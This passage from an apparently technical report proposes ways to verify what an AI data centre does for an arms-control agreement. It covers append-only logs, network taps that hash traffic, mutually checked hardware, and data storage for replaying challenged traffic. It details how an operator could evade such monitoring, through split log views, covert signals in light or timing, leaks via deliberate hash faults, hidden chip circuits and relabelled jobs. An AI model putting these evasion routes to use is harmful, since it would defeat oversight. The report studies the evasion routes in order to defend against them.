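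Inconsistent heads can result from mistakes as well as fraud. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, and four of the failed logs had inconsistent heads. One keeper had reused a live log's key for a test log, another had botched a recovery, and a third had ruined two logs by connecting a test log to a live database. In a cluster, a spare tap with a copy of a working tap's key could produce the same inconsistency. Ayer recommends software that detects a reused key and prevents two machines from writing to the same log.

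### The move to tiles

In older logs, a server looked up entries in a database and calculated each proof on request. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed a simpler design, in which the log stores its tree as tiles. These are small files that each hold a fixed part of the tree, usually 256 hashes, and never change once full. Any web server can deliver them, and readers assemble their own proofs. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes this design as cheaper to run and more reliable.

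*Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced that Chrome would accept receipts from these logs starting in March 2025, at first only alongside a receipt from an older log. Chrome also required tile-based logs to publish entries within a minute, instead of the usual day. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, then planned to stop writing to its older logs in November 2025 and shut them down in February 2026. *Static CT Logs* (Suvorov, 2026) found that, as of March 2026, most tile-based logs ran either Sunlight or TesseraCT. A serious bug in either program could therefore affect many logs at once.

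MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* objects that the change stops readers from requesting a proof by an entry's hash, and that Chrome is using its market position to bypass the standards bodies. Losing lookup by hash would hardly matter in a cluster, where challenges refer to entries by number.

Tiles suit the operator's own storage, since a traffic log never needs to edit or delete an entry. Ayer attributes six of the 23 failures to an unsuitable storage model, usually a database. Tiles are less suitable for sending proofs to an auditor who holds only log heads. For a year of the example cluster's ungrouped traffic, a proof would take seven tiles, about 57 kilobytes instead of 1.7, and would show the auditor many more hashes of neighbouring traffic.

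### The loss of Raio 2025h2a

In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare launched Raio, a family of tile-based logs. *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) gives a timeline of how one of them failed. On 29 July Cloudflare asked Chrome and Apple to approve the logs. About 18 hours later, one log failed to write some tiles to storage and then failed to reload its last good state. A recent software change had removed the safeguard for this double fault, so the log kept running without the missing tiles, which nobody could recover.

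Cloudflare's own monitor got an error message 47 minutes later but did not raise an alarm. Andrew Ayer, who runs an independent monitor, noticed the gap, and Google reported it to Cloudflare about 27 hours after the failure. Cloudflare withdrew its request within 35 minutes and later started a replacement log. No website was affected because browsers had not yet approved the original log.

Ayer found another fault in August. Each entry in a certificate log comes with a list of the certificates that connect it to a trusted authority, and some of Raio's lists were incomplete. The tree did not cover these lists, so Cloudflare could correct them without changing any root. Chrome's team approved a repair that would leave no sign of the fault in the logs. In IPng's Halloumi log, by contrast, a software bug put incorrect data into the tree itself at two entries. Correcting that data would have meant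 the tree no longer matched the log's signed heads. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records the log's retirement on 8 September.

The freedom that Cloudflare used for an honest repair would be a serious weakness in a cluster. If the manifest is kept outside the log, the operator can relabel a forbidden job after learning which hash the auditor has challenged. The operator should therefore commit to each version of the manifest and log that commitment before the auditor chooses its challenges.

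Public access helped in both Raio incidents, but one attentive person found both faults. Monitors find damage only in the parts they read. *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* (Stradling, 2026) describes a case in which the operator of a monitor reported that some entries were unreadable in a log run by the certificate authority Sectigo. Sectigo suspected that a recent outage was the cause. Nobody had requested those entries in the roughly six days between the end of the outage and the first error. The original data behind a cluster's hashes might go unread for months.

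### What a cluster's log has to do differently

The table compares Certificate Transparency with the kind of private log that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

| | Certificate Transparency | Cluster log |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the entries | Anyone | The operator and the auditor, who see hashes; the evaluation environment sees challenged traffic |
| Who wants an entry included | The website and its certificate authority | An honest operator, for all its work; a cheating one, only for its permitted work |
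| Who watches | Anyone who runs a monitor | The auditor, and any witnesses that the parties accept |
| Who runs the log | Organisations that browser makers have approved | A tap on the operator's premises |
| What makes it complete | Browsers refuse certificates without receipts | A tap on every link out of a monitored perimeter |

The most important difference between public logs and a private log is the incentive to keep the log complete. Browsers reject a certificate that is missing from the public logs, and the website loses visitors, so even a dishonest authority has to log a false certificate before it can fool a browser. But an operator who trains a forbidden model gains from every frame missing from the private log, and the cluster keeps working when the record is incomplete.

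Customers' software could reject any output from the cluster that lacks a receipt from the tap, much as browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging. This check would expose an operator who routed ordinary business around the taps. It would not help with smuggled results, because their recipients are part of the fraud and would accept them without a receipt. A complete log therefore depends on where the tap is placed and on a physical search for other ways out of the cluster.

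An active tap, which forwards the signal, could still apply the same principle to the cable by releasing each frame only after adding it to a hash. Any frame it failed to record would not get out. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026), a draft standard, takes a similar approach for the web by building the public log into the certificate itself. A passive splitter can't hold back unrecorded frames, because the light reaches its destination whether or not the recorder is working.

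In six of the failures Ayer lists, a log issued a receipt for a certificate and then never included it. He advises logs to sign and store a new head before issuing a receipt, which also slows submissions when a log is overloaded. That rule would be too strict for an active tap that signs one head a second, because the tap would have to hold up to 50 gigabytes of traffic from a 400-gigabit link and delay each message by up to a second. Releasing each frame once it has been added to the hash is a reasonable compromise, although a power failure could then leave up to a second of released traffic not covered by any signed head.

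A cluster also lacks the web's spare logs. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reported in September 2025 that five organisations ran the logs holding most of the world's certificates. When DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log had unrecoverable errors that July, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced that existing certificates would continue to work if they also had a receipt from another live log. If the only tap on a cable fails, there is no second record of what crossed it. Two taps from different makers would provide one, but they would need more equipment and, if passive, lose more light.

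### Publishing only checksums

Certificates are public anyway, so a certificate log doesn't need to keep its entries secret. Sigsum publishes less: when a software developer signs a checksum of a new release, the log records only the checksum, the signature and a fingerprint of the developer's public key. Users receive the release together with an inclusion proof and a log head that witnesses have countersigned. An outsider can see that a particular key signed something at about a particular time, but has to get the file from elsewhere to learn what was signed.

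Logging is meant to expose misuse of the key. A thief who signs a malicious update has to log its checksum, or users' software will reject the update. The developer can then spot a signature that it never made.

A cluster could use this method to protect a tap's signing key. The tap would submit a checksum of each log head, and the auditor would accept only heads that appeared in the outside log. Someone with a stolen key would have to publish a checksum of every false head there, and the operator and the auditor could compare it with what the tap had sent. If the tap adds secret random values to its hashes, nobody can guess the root inside the head, so the checksum reveals nothing about the traffic. Each entry takes 128 bytes, so one a second would take about 4 gigabytes a year. Submitting all of the example cluster's 2 million grouped hashes a second would take 8 petabytes a year and bring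 little extra benefit.

### Directories that hide their entries

Encrypted messaging has a related problem, because an app gets a friend's public key from the messaging company, and a dishonest company could supply its own key and read the messages. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed that the company commit to its whole directory of keys in a tree and regularly sign the root. Each user's app checks that the directory still shows the right key for that user. WhatsApp has since adopted a system of this general kind, known as key transparency.

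The company should not publish a list of its users, and outsiders could easily guess the names behind plain hashes. CONIKS therefore uses a verifiable random function to choose each name's place in the tree. Calculating the place requires the company's secret key, so outsiders cannot test likely names offline. The company can still prove to anyone who asks about a name that its answer is correct.

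A tap's log needs no such function, because an entry's place is its sequence number, which is not secret. It would be more useful for the operator's manifest. Each name has exactly one possible place in a CONIKS tree, so an empty place proves that the name is absent. A log in order of arrival offers no short proof of absence. An operator could index its declared jobs by model and prove that it had declared none under a withdrawn model's name, without listing the others. This would prove only that no such declaration existed, since the operator might still have run the model under a different name.

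Key transparency works because each user knows the right key and has a reason to check it. Customers of an AI service could similarly check that the manifest lists their own requests, but no customer would notice if a secret training run were missing from it.

### Apple's log of server software

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which uses Apple's own servers to run AI requests that are too large for a phone. Apple uses a public append-only log to publish a hash (called a measurement) of every software version these servers run. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers that can show, using their security hardware, that they run a logged version. Unless Apple defeats that hardware, it must log any software it uses on these requests, just as certificate authorities must log their certificates for browsers to accept them.

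Apple's log contains no requests or answers, so an auditor can't use it to find out what a server did in the past. It also covers only servers that must prove to a phone what software they are running. Apple could run any software on machines that no phone contacts, and a cluster operator training a forbidden model would likewise use machines outside the log. The parties to a cluster agreement could still keep a similar log of the software inside a tap, since both sides need to trust that software.

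A private log can also use Apple's approach to timing. Apple promised to release the software images for inspection within 90 days of logging their measurements. Publishing a hash commits the operator to the content immediately, and the operator can release the content later, when it is less sensitive.

### PeerReview

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) is the closest precedent for a cluster log. It describes a way to find misbehaving computers in a network without a central authority. Each computer records the messages it sends and receives in a private, hash-chained log. With every message, it also sends a signed log head that covers the message, and the recipient returns a signed acknowledgement. The sender then cannot drop that message from its log without contradicting the log head that the recipient holds.

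Other computers act as witnesses and do more than countersign log heads. They collect the signed heads from every computer that the one being checked has sent messages to, download its log and check that the two agree. Then they run the logged inputs through a clean copy of the software it is supposed to run. If the copy's outputs differ from those in the log, the log is proof of misbehaviour that any outsider can check. A computer that refuses to hand over its log remains under suspicion until it does.

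Like PeerReview, a cluster log combines private records, early commitments and replay. They differ mainly in secrecy and in who can be trusted to report a message. PeerReview's witnesses read the full log, which an AI company would never allow, so the cluster designs move this step into an evaluation environment. PeerReview also relies on honest recipients to report messages. If two dishonest computers both omit a message from their logs, and it never affects an honest computer, no witness will detect it. An operator smuggling out model weights would be sending them to a dishonest recipient of this kind. The tap replaces the honest recipient because it holds evidence of the message whatever the actual recipient does.

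### Witnesses from several states

If an agreement has one auditor, which receives every head directly from the tap, a split view could deceive few people. Witnesses would mainly help settle later disputes about who lost a hash and give newcomers a history they can trust. With several auditors, an operator that controls a tap's signing key has more opportunity to show each a different log, so witnesses become much more important.

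A log could have seven witnesses and require five of them to sign each new head. If the operator's allies supplied two witnesses, the auditor's allies two and neutral states three, neither alliance could approve a split view or block a new head by itself. Each witness would receive only heads and consistency proofs. If each signed once a second, the signatures would add about 14 gigabytes a year in total.

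These heads would still reveal how busy the cluster is, because each one contains the number of entries so far. A witness that receives a head every second might notice an outage, a product launch or a large training run. The tap could hide this by adding blank entries to keep the count rising at a constant rate. The blanks would need secret random values as well, or a witness could recognise a hash in a consistency proof that covered only blanks. A simpler option is to send witnesses one head a day, which shows them only the daily total, and leave closer monitoring to the auditor.

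Another solution is to delay publication. The witnesses receive a hash of each head immediately and the head itself a month later. They can't check consistency until the head arrives, but the hash lets them detect any change made in the meantime. The figures may have little commercial value after a month, though military users might want a longer delay.

Auditors could also exchange heads directly and demand a consistency proof whenever the entry counts differ. The counts reveal the traffic volume to each auditor, but they probably know it already from the flow of hashes. This method works only if someone compares the heads. Zhang's log of AI agents' actions exports roots for this purpose, but the prototype has no mechanism for exchanging them.

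The parties should also agree in advance on what a signed head proves. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, 2026) describes a dispute over two neighbouring entries in a certificate log. Their timestamps implied that the log had published one of them late. The log's keeper replied that it had never issued receipts for those entries. Ayer argued that the signed head was proof enough, because a log that helped an authority backdate certificates could withhold the receipts. Philippe Boneff, another participant, thought the timestamps were suspicious but questioned whether they proved a violation. Two rival governments would find such an argument much harder to resolve after an accusation.

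### Putting log heads in a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under common rules. Anyone can read a root stored on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, and altering that root later is extremely difficult. Storing roots this way seems attractive to states that can't agree on witnesses.

Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, tested the idea for stored files. They stored the root of a tree of file hashes in a program on a local test version of Ethereum, then modified or deleted files and ran an audit. In the tests with several damaged files, the audit found all 2,205 modified and 830 deleted files, with no false alarms. As with other hash trees, this result is more a check that the code works than a measure of security. Storing the root used 91,863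 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, and storing 1,000 separate hashes used 252 times as much.

The price depends on the market. If a unit of gas costs ten billionths of an ether and an ether costs $3,000, each root costs

$$91{,}863 \times 10^{-8} \times \$3{,}000 \approx \$2.76$$

Publishing one root a day to Ethereum for a whole cluster would cost about $1,000 a year. Ethereum adds a block roughly every 12 seconds, and publishing a root in every block would cost about $7 million a year. Kao warns that such fees are often unpredictable. Seven witnesses could instead countersign a root every second for the price of a few servers.

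The blockchain also checks less than a witness does. Tadi and colleagues point out that the program never receives the files, cannot detect tampering by itself, and does not protect against data that were already wrong when the owner computed the root. It accepts any root the owner has signed, including one that contradicts the previous root. A more elaborate program could require a consistency proof first, but it would cost more and its additional code might contain mistakes. The parties would also have to agree on one program in advance. Otherwise, an operator could register two and send each auditor to a different one.

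A blockchain offers stronger protection than witnesses when the witnesses may not be trustworthy. If two great powers secretly agreed to rewrite last year's logs and persuaded their allies to sign the new version, it still would not match a root stored on the blockchain at the time. Rewriting the chain would require control of a large share of its resources, which is beyond most attackers but perhaps not beyond a determined major state. Printing a hash in several newspapers would work nearly as well.

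For a treaty among a handful of states, witnesses are the better choice for frequent checks because they are fast, cheap to run and able to refuse an inconsistent head. Anchoring one hash a day is a sensible addition. If that hash covers all the taps' heads together, the public can learn from it only that the log is still running.

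## Making the recording device checkable by both sides

Witnesses and published log heads protect a record once it exists, but they cannot show whether the tap recorded the traffic accurately. The tap reads an AI company's confidential traffic inside the company's building. The auditor relies on it to hash every frame correctly, and the operator must be sure that only hashes reach the auditor.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, an inspector wants to measure its radiation to confirm that it is real, but the raw measurements could reveal how it is built. The instrument therefore needs an information barrier, which *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)*, a paper on such measurements, defines as hardware and software that reveal only non-sensitive information and ensure that this information accurately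 reflects what the instrument measured. The host state cares most about keeping the sensitive information secret, while the inspector cares most about getting an accurate result.

A device that only computes hashes is easier to check than a radiation detector, because a given stretch of traffic has only one correct hash, while radiation readings vary slightly from one measurement to the next. The operator has the traffic and can compute the hash itself, but the auditor cannot. In the Secure Gateway Device, designed by Cankaya and colleagues, the auditor therefore supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and the operator checks everything the processor sends out.

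### Inside the Secure Gateway Device

When a chatbot's answer is leaving the data centre, it first reaches an active warden, a component that rewrites traffic to remove hidden messages. The warden sets unused padding to zero, replaces certain header values with random ones, and releases the frames on a fixed schedule. The auditor's processor then hashes the payloads, while the answer continues to the customer.

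The hash leaves the processor as pulses of light on a dedicated fibre. As with the March request, a splitter gives the operator a copy to compare with its own hash of the answer. If the processor has sent a piece of the answer instead of a hash, the values will differ. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the operator from using its branch of the fibre to interfere with the auditor's.

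The auditor's processor could also hide a signal in the light that an ordinary receiver would miss, so comparing the bits is not enough. The hash therefore passes through a forwarding stage that belongs to the operator, which converts the light into an electrical signal, reads the bits and sends them on with a new laser at times the operator chooses. This removes anything the processor added to the light or the timing.

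The operator could alter a hash while forwarding it, so a splitter after the forwarding stage sends a copy of the forwarded hash back to the auditor's processor, which compares it with the original. Each side handles the hash with its own equipment and doesn't have to trust the other's.

A splitter lets the operator detect a leak but does not prevent it. With grouped frames, the example cluster's taps send about 64 megabytes of hashes a second. If the auditor's processors replaced all of them with stolen data and the operator took one second to disconnect the fibre, about 64 megabytes would have leaked. This is a tiny part of a one-terabyte model, but an encryption key can be as short as a single hash.

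The forwarding stage could prevent this by holding each hash until the operator has confirmed it. Holding a second's worth of hashes would take only 64 megabytes of memory. Cankaya proposes that the evaluation environment compare results before releasing them, and the same rule would suit the tap. A dishonest processor could still pass information to the auditor by deliberately sending a wrong hash, because the auditor would notice that the hash had been withheld. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit and suggests that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

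Holding hashes back also gives the operator an excuse to withhold correct ones. The auditor's processor would detect this, but there is still no secure way for it to raise an alarm, partly because any alarm line out of the building could also carry stolen data. Signed log heads would show the auditor that hashes were missing, but not which side had caused the loss.

The operator's and auditor's hashes can also differ when neither has cheated. A processor loses frames when hashing falls behind the incoming traffic, as happened in Amodo Design's bench test, and the hashes won't match if the auditor's processor loses a frame that the operator recorded. The processor needs spare capacity for the busiest moments, or false alarms will make the comparison useless. Cankaya also suggests building taps with several simple processors from different supply chains and comparing their results. A processor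 from a neutral country could help settle a dispute between the operator and the auditor.

The splitters and isolators are the only parts that both sides have to trust. A splitter has no logic that could hide a program, and an inspector can examine its fused glass under a microscope. If a full examination would destroy the part, Cankaya recommends making it replaceable during operation, so that either side can demand any splitter at any time and take it to a laboratory. Inspectors must also check that the fibres run where the plans show them, because a working splitter on the wrong cable would give the auditor's processor an accurate copy of the wrong traffic.

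Hashing does not reveal information concealed within permitted traffic, which Cankaya and colleagues call the largest remaining weakness of their design.

### Random numbers from two rivals

The warden needs a source of random values for the headers. Some header fields, such as the number from which a connection starts counting its data, must be unpredictable because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection. Generating them with a published formula would therefore be unsafe. If only the operator or only the auditor chose the values, that party could encode a message in them.

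Cankaya and colleagues have both sides produce the numbers together through a coin-flip protocol. Suppose the warden needs four random bits. The operator's generator picks 1011 and the auditor's picks 0110. Before revealing these values, each generator sends the other a commitment:

$$c = H(v \,\|\, r)$$

Here $v$ is the four-bit value and $r$ is a long random string that stops the other side from guessing $v$. Once both commitments have arrived, the generators reveal their values and strings, and each checks that the other's match its commitment. They then combine the values with the XOR operation, which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ:

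$$1011 \oplus 0110 = 1101$$

The warden uses 1101. If either the auditor or the operator chose its value at random, all 16 results were equally likely, whatever the other chose.

The commitments are needed because the two sides cannot reveal their values at exactly the same instant. Without them, an operator who wanted the result 0000 could wait for the auditor to reveal 0110 and then claim to have picked 0110 too. The commitments prevent this by fixing the operator's choice of 1011 before the auditor reveals its value.

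The party that reveals last still has a small advantage. It learns the result first and, if it dislikes it, could pretend that its generator had failed. The parties can limit this by jointly generating a long list of values at once and counting every failure to reveal as a fault. A party that rejected seven lists and accepted the eighth would in effect have chosen one list out of eight, and that choice carries only three bits of information however long the lists are.

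Preparing the values in bulk also avoids delaying the traffic. A gateway that handles 1,000 new connections a second, each needing a 16-bit and a 32-bit value, will use 6 kilobytes of random data a second, or about 520 megabytes a day. The warden must take the values in order, since it could otherwise pick the ones it preferred. Both sides know the list, so each can watch the outgoing headers through its own splitter and check that each value is the next one on the list.

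### Why the design avoids a jointly trusted chip

A single chip that both governments trusted would make most of this equipment unnecessary. Cankaya recommends that researchers give this idea very low priority, largely because of what happened in nuclear arms control. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that almost thirty years of work on information barriers had produced no viable and widely accepted system. Researchers had built several prototypes but struggled to show that they contained no hidden switches. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

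Testing a chip can show only that it gives correct answers to the inputs tried, so it can miss a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives one particular pattern. If that pattern is 64 bits long, a laboratory trying a billion patterns a second would need up to 585 years to find it.

Looking inside the chip may not help either. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the trace elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The sabotage added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. An attacker could also leave the approved design alone and put a different piece of silicon inside the package. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single method of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly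 capable attacker.

Kütt and Glaser addressed this by building a prototype inspection system around a very old processor, the 6502, which has only about 4,200 transistors. Its designers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had little reason to hide anything in it that would help a state cheat. Its components are about 8 micrometres in size, which is very large by modern standards.

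A 6502 is much too slow for a network tap, because it runs at around a million clock cycles a second and a 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second. The hashing circuit that Cankaya and colleagues propose is also far more complex than a 6502. One block of the circuit uses about 5,500 lookup tables, the basic units of an FPGA, and each table contains many transistors.

Other arms-control researchers have tried to remove digital electronics altogether. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) note that an attacker can manipulate hardware below the transistor level and may be able to extract its cryptographic keys. They built a passive sensor whose material produces trustworthy data by itself. The PHENIX researchers developed an analogue information barrier. The gateway's splitters follow the same principle, but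 glass cannot compute a cryptographic hash, so the design still needs digital processors. It only removes the need for both sides to trust the same processor.

Each side still needs a processor it can trust. FPGAs help because the buyer configures them after manufacture, although some parts, such as the input and output connections, have fixed positions that an attacker could target. Cankaya's standard is stricter and treats every chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made and assembled it in its own country. Few countries could meet that standard for a fast FPGA. A state without a suitable chip industry would have to rely on an ally's processor, or use several from countries that are unlikely to conspire with one another.

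### Attested hardware and secure enclosures

The main alternative is to make a single device that can prove what it is. Aarne (2025) argued in a May talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, that operators should be able to make verifiable claims to outsiders about how a data centre is set up and what it is running. Processors and network chips can already do part of this through attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Confidential computing extends this to the program running in a protected area of the chip. Aarne proposed combining these functions across the whole building and adding tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls.

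A tap built this way could prove to both sides that it was running the published hashing program. The operator would not need a second set of processors to recompute every hash, and there would be fewer splitters and forwarding stages to install and inspect. Attestation could also be used to check some claims without the replay that a log of hashes requires. Aarne's examples include proving that a model is running with particular safeguards, or that its design includes human-readable reasoning, without disclosing its weights.

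Attestation also has a stronger commercial case than a gateway. Customers want evidence that a cloud provider is protecting their data, so chip makers have a reason to develop attestation even without a treaty. Few customers would pay for a gateway designed to satisfy a rival government. Aarne acknowledges that the existing technologies are a patchwork and need further research and precise standards before a law or an agreement could require them.

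These savings depend on both sides trusting more people: the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever controls its signing keys. Both sides also have to believe that no government has pressured any of them. Cankaya thinks it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own. Attestation also can't rule out a hidden circuit that copies the data while the chip correctly reports that it is running the approved program.

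A domestic regulator may find this risk acceptable. The regulator and the company are often subject to the same courts, and a company caught sabotaging chips could face criminal charges. Attested taps would probably also be cheaper and quicker to introduce domestically. The argument for separate processors is much stronger between rival states, because each may suspect the other of being able to compromise the supplier.

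The gateway still needs an enclosure, because the operator might open the auditor's processor, extract the signing key and install a replica that hashes invented traffic. Replay or physical evidence might then be the only way to expose the fraud. The operator can continuously check the auditor's processor by comparing hashes, but the auditor has no equally direct way to confirm that its processor has not been replaced.

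For the auditor, Cankaya's note on taps recommends tamper-evident enclosures, cameras, a vetted supply chain, and circuits formally proven correct. For the operator, it recommends open designs, strict limits on what leaves the device, and the right to take hardware apart. Attestation can be an extra layer in the same device. Cankaya and colleagues also welcome transparent supply chains as an added defence, provided the design does not depend on them.

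### What has been built

The Secure Gateway Device is still only a design, supported by a simulation and by separate components that other teams have built. The Python simulation runs at about 39 megabits a second and would need to be about 2,600 times faster to handle a single 100-gigabit link. Its speed is a poor guide to what dedicated hardware could do, since Python is slow for this kind of work.

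The strongest evidence on speed comes from NetWarden, an active warden that Xing and colleagues at Rice University described in 2020. It uses a reprogrammed commercial network switch to clean headers and timing. According to Cankaya and colleagues, it worked on 100-gigabit links and could track 200,000 connections at once, more than they expect at the edge of a data centre. Google's Espresso system, which manages the company's traffic with other networks, processed 37 gigabits a second in software on one ordinary server.

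Each system had one owner whom everyone involved trusted, so nobody had to prove to a rival that NetWarden chose header values fairly, or hide Espresso's traffic from an auditor. The systems show that hardware can rewrite or process traffic quickly enough, but they do not test the mutual checks. NetWarden's switch is also a complex programmable chip. Cankaya expects a treaty to require a simpler device, with the warden's functions wired directly into an FPGA, and writes that nobody has made one yet.

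Amodo Design's bench test covered only the hashing. The set-up had no splitter for the operator, no forwarding stage and no second processor to recompute the hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues released the first version of their design in April 2026. In his later system overview, Cankaya writes that the arrangement of mutually distrusting processors still needs engineering tests and attempts by specialists to break it. He also asks how to install the taps securely and how to power them. The power supply matters because an electrical cable is another connection between the auditor's device and the operator's building.

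Cankaya and colleagues suggest a small first demonstration with one server running a model, one FPGA-based gateway and one server to check the results. They argue that a larger system would mostly need more of the same hardware. This is plausible for the hashing, which divides easily among many devices, but less convincing for physical security, because the auditor has to protect the enclosure of every additional gateway. They themselves expect physical security to become the main difficulty at full scale.

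## Keeping the original data and declaring what they contain

Even a well-guarded gateway gives the auditor only hashes, and nobody can reconstruct the traffic from a hash. If the operator loses the original data, the hash still shows that something crossed the cable at about a certain time, but the auditor can no longer use it to check a claim about what that was. A nearly complete copy doesn't help, because the hash will match only if every bit is the same.

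Cankaya's note on taps leaves storage to the operator, since altered data would not match the hashes. The operator can store either every byte that the tap hashed or enough information to reproduce those bytes exactly.

### Storing the bytes or regenerating them

Storing the bytes is simpler, and Cankaya regards it as a solved engineering problem. If the tap hashes only payloads, the operator can discard the headers. If it hashes whole frames, the operator also needs every random header value, such as port numbers and session identifiers. The gateway replaces some of these values in outgoing traffic, so the operator would have to record that traffic after the replacement.

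On an encrypted link, the operator also needs to keep the session keys, whether it stores the ciphertext or stores the unencrypted data and encrypts it again when challenged. The keys take up little space. At 1,000 new connections a second and 32 bytes a key, a year's keys would fill about one terabyte.

Regeneration can save a lot of space because the packaging around each token, which includes an identifier, time and model name, is repetitive. Cankaya and colleagues think the operator could probably rebuild this packaging from the tokens and a few rules. The operator would still need to store any field the rules cannot predict.

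Frames are harder to rebuild than text. A server's operating system splits a stream into frames, and Cankaya notes that the split varies from run to run. Three 200-byte messages might leave in three frames on one run and a single frame on the next, which would shift the start of every later hashing group. He reports that custom networking software can produce identical frames every time, and that unpublished research has demonstrated this across several machines. A simpler solution is to record the length of each frame, which takes two bytes, or 1 per cent of a 200-byte message.

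An operator could go further and delete the answers too, planning to run the model again if challenged. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists what it would have to save to get the same output to the last bit:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights, in the number format used
- the way the model was divided among chips
- the versions of all the software
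- the number of requests processed together at each step

The result applies to Nvidia systems that avoid floating-point atomic functions, which can add numbers in a different order on each run. Some newer software, such as DeepSeek-V4's, makes the last item unnecessary. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built around such repeatability. Each answer comes with a pointer to a stored record that lets a checker run the request again.

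Deleting the answers would save very little money. Each token's number in a 200,000-token vocabulary fits in three bytes, so a year's output from a 100,000-chip cluster would fit on about €340,000 worth of drives. If the operator deleted the answers, it would have to keep the same chips, or an exact emulation of them, working for as long as the auditor could issue challenges. Whether or not it keeps the answers, the operator should store the settings, because replay needs them, and must store the prompts, because no model can regenerate them.

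### A year of traffic from 100,000 chips

Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit for storage at their example cluster of 100,000 chips. They assume that it sends 200 million tokens a second all year, each in its own 200-byte message and its own frame. The original data then amount to

$$2\times10^8 \times 200 \text{ bytes} \times 31{,}536{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 1.26\times10^{18} \text{ bytes}$$

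or 1,260 petabytes. At their drive price, which dates from early 2026, this takes 45,000 drives and costs €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The table compares this with the hashes and with a compact record. For each frame, the compact record has three bytes for the token, two for the frame's length and eight for a number identifying the answer.

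| Kept for one year | Volume | Drives | Price of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash of every frame | 200 PB | 7,200 | €3.6 million |
| A hash of every 100 frames | 2 PB | 72 | €36,000 |
| Every payload as sent | 1,260 PB | 45,000 | €22.5 million |
| Compact record, with packaging rebuilt on demand | 82 PB | 2,900 | €1.5 million |

Hashing frames in groups does not reduce the amount of original data the operator has to store, but rebuilding the packaging would cut the operator's storage by a factor of about 15.

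Several of the paper's assumptions inflate the estimate. No cluster answers chatbot requests at full capacity all year, and the authors call it unrealistic to give every message its own frame. They also leave out compression, which should work well on near-identical packaging. Putting ten tokens in each message, as they recommend to prevent guessing, would reduce the total to about 150 petabytes if each extra token added four characters. Together, they expect such changes to cut storage by several orders of magnitude.

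The price covers one copy on bare drives and leaves out servers, backup and electricity. If 1 per cent of the drives failed in a year and the operator had no second copy, about 32 of the auditor's 3,200 challenges would hit missing data, and an honest operator would appear to be cheating. A full second copy would double the price. Adding four drives of check data to every ten drives of traffic would raise it by 40 per cent, and the data would survive the failure of any four of the fourteen. Electricity is a smaller expense. If each drive used 8 watts and power cost €0.10 a kilowatt-hour, running all 45,000 would cost about €315,000 a year.

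The paper also leaves out prompts, on the grounds that packaging would take up ten times as much space even with 20 input tokens for every output token. That ratio assumes one byte per input token. At four bytes each, the prompts would add 40 per cent, or about €9 million. But the DeepSeek figures in Cankaya's note imply only slightly more than one input token per output token, which would add about 2 per cent.

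The biggest uncertainty is how much traffic other than chatbot traffic crosses the edge of a data centre. Cankaya's note allowed for 100 times the chatbot traffic when estimating the cost of taps, and the taps were still cheap. But for a data centre with 200,000 chips, storing a year of traffic at that rate would take 8.4 million drives costing €4.2 billion, about half the price of Colossus 1. The hundredfold margin was a precaution, and much of the extra traffic might be datasets and software that the operator needs to store only once. Even so, someone would need to measure real edge traffic to establish that full storage is affordable.

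These figures exclude east-west traffic. At full speed, the links from a single pod to its neighbours would carry enough data to fill all 45,000 drives in under 14 hours.

### What goes into the manifest

The stored data are of little use if the operator cannot tell which parts belong to a challenged hash. For the example of 150-frame groups and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens, the manifest would contain these entries:

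| Hash | Frames in the group | Declared content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–120 | Answer to prompt 1, tokens 1–120 |
| 1 | 121–150 | Answer to prompt 2, tokens 1–30 |
| 2 | 1–40 | Answer to prompt 2, tokens 31–70 |
| 2 | 41–150 | Whatever crossed the link next |

If the auditor challenges hash 2, the operator looks up the entry and retrieves prompt 2 and its answer. The evaluation environment also needs the first 30 tokens, because each token a model generates depends on the earlier ones. Those tokens are under hash 1, so the operator has to open that group too. The prompt entered the building earlier, under a different hash, which the manifest should also identify. Otherwise, the operator could invent a prompt to suit the answer.

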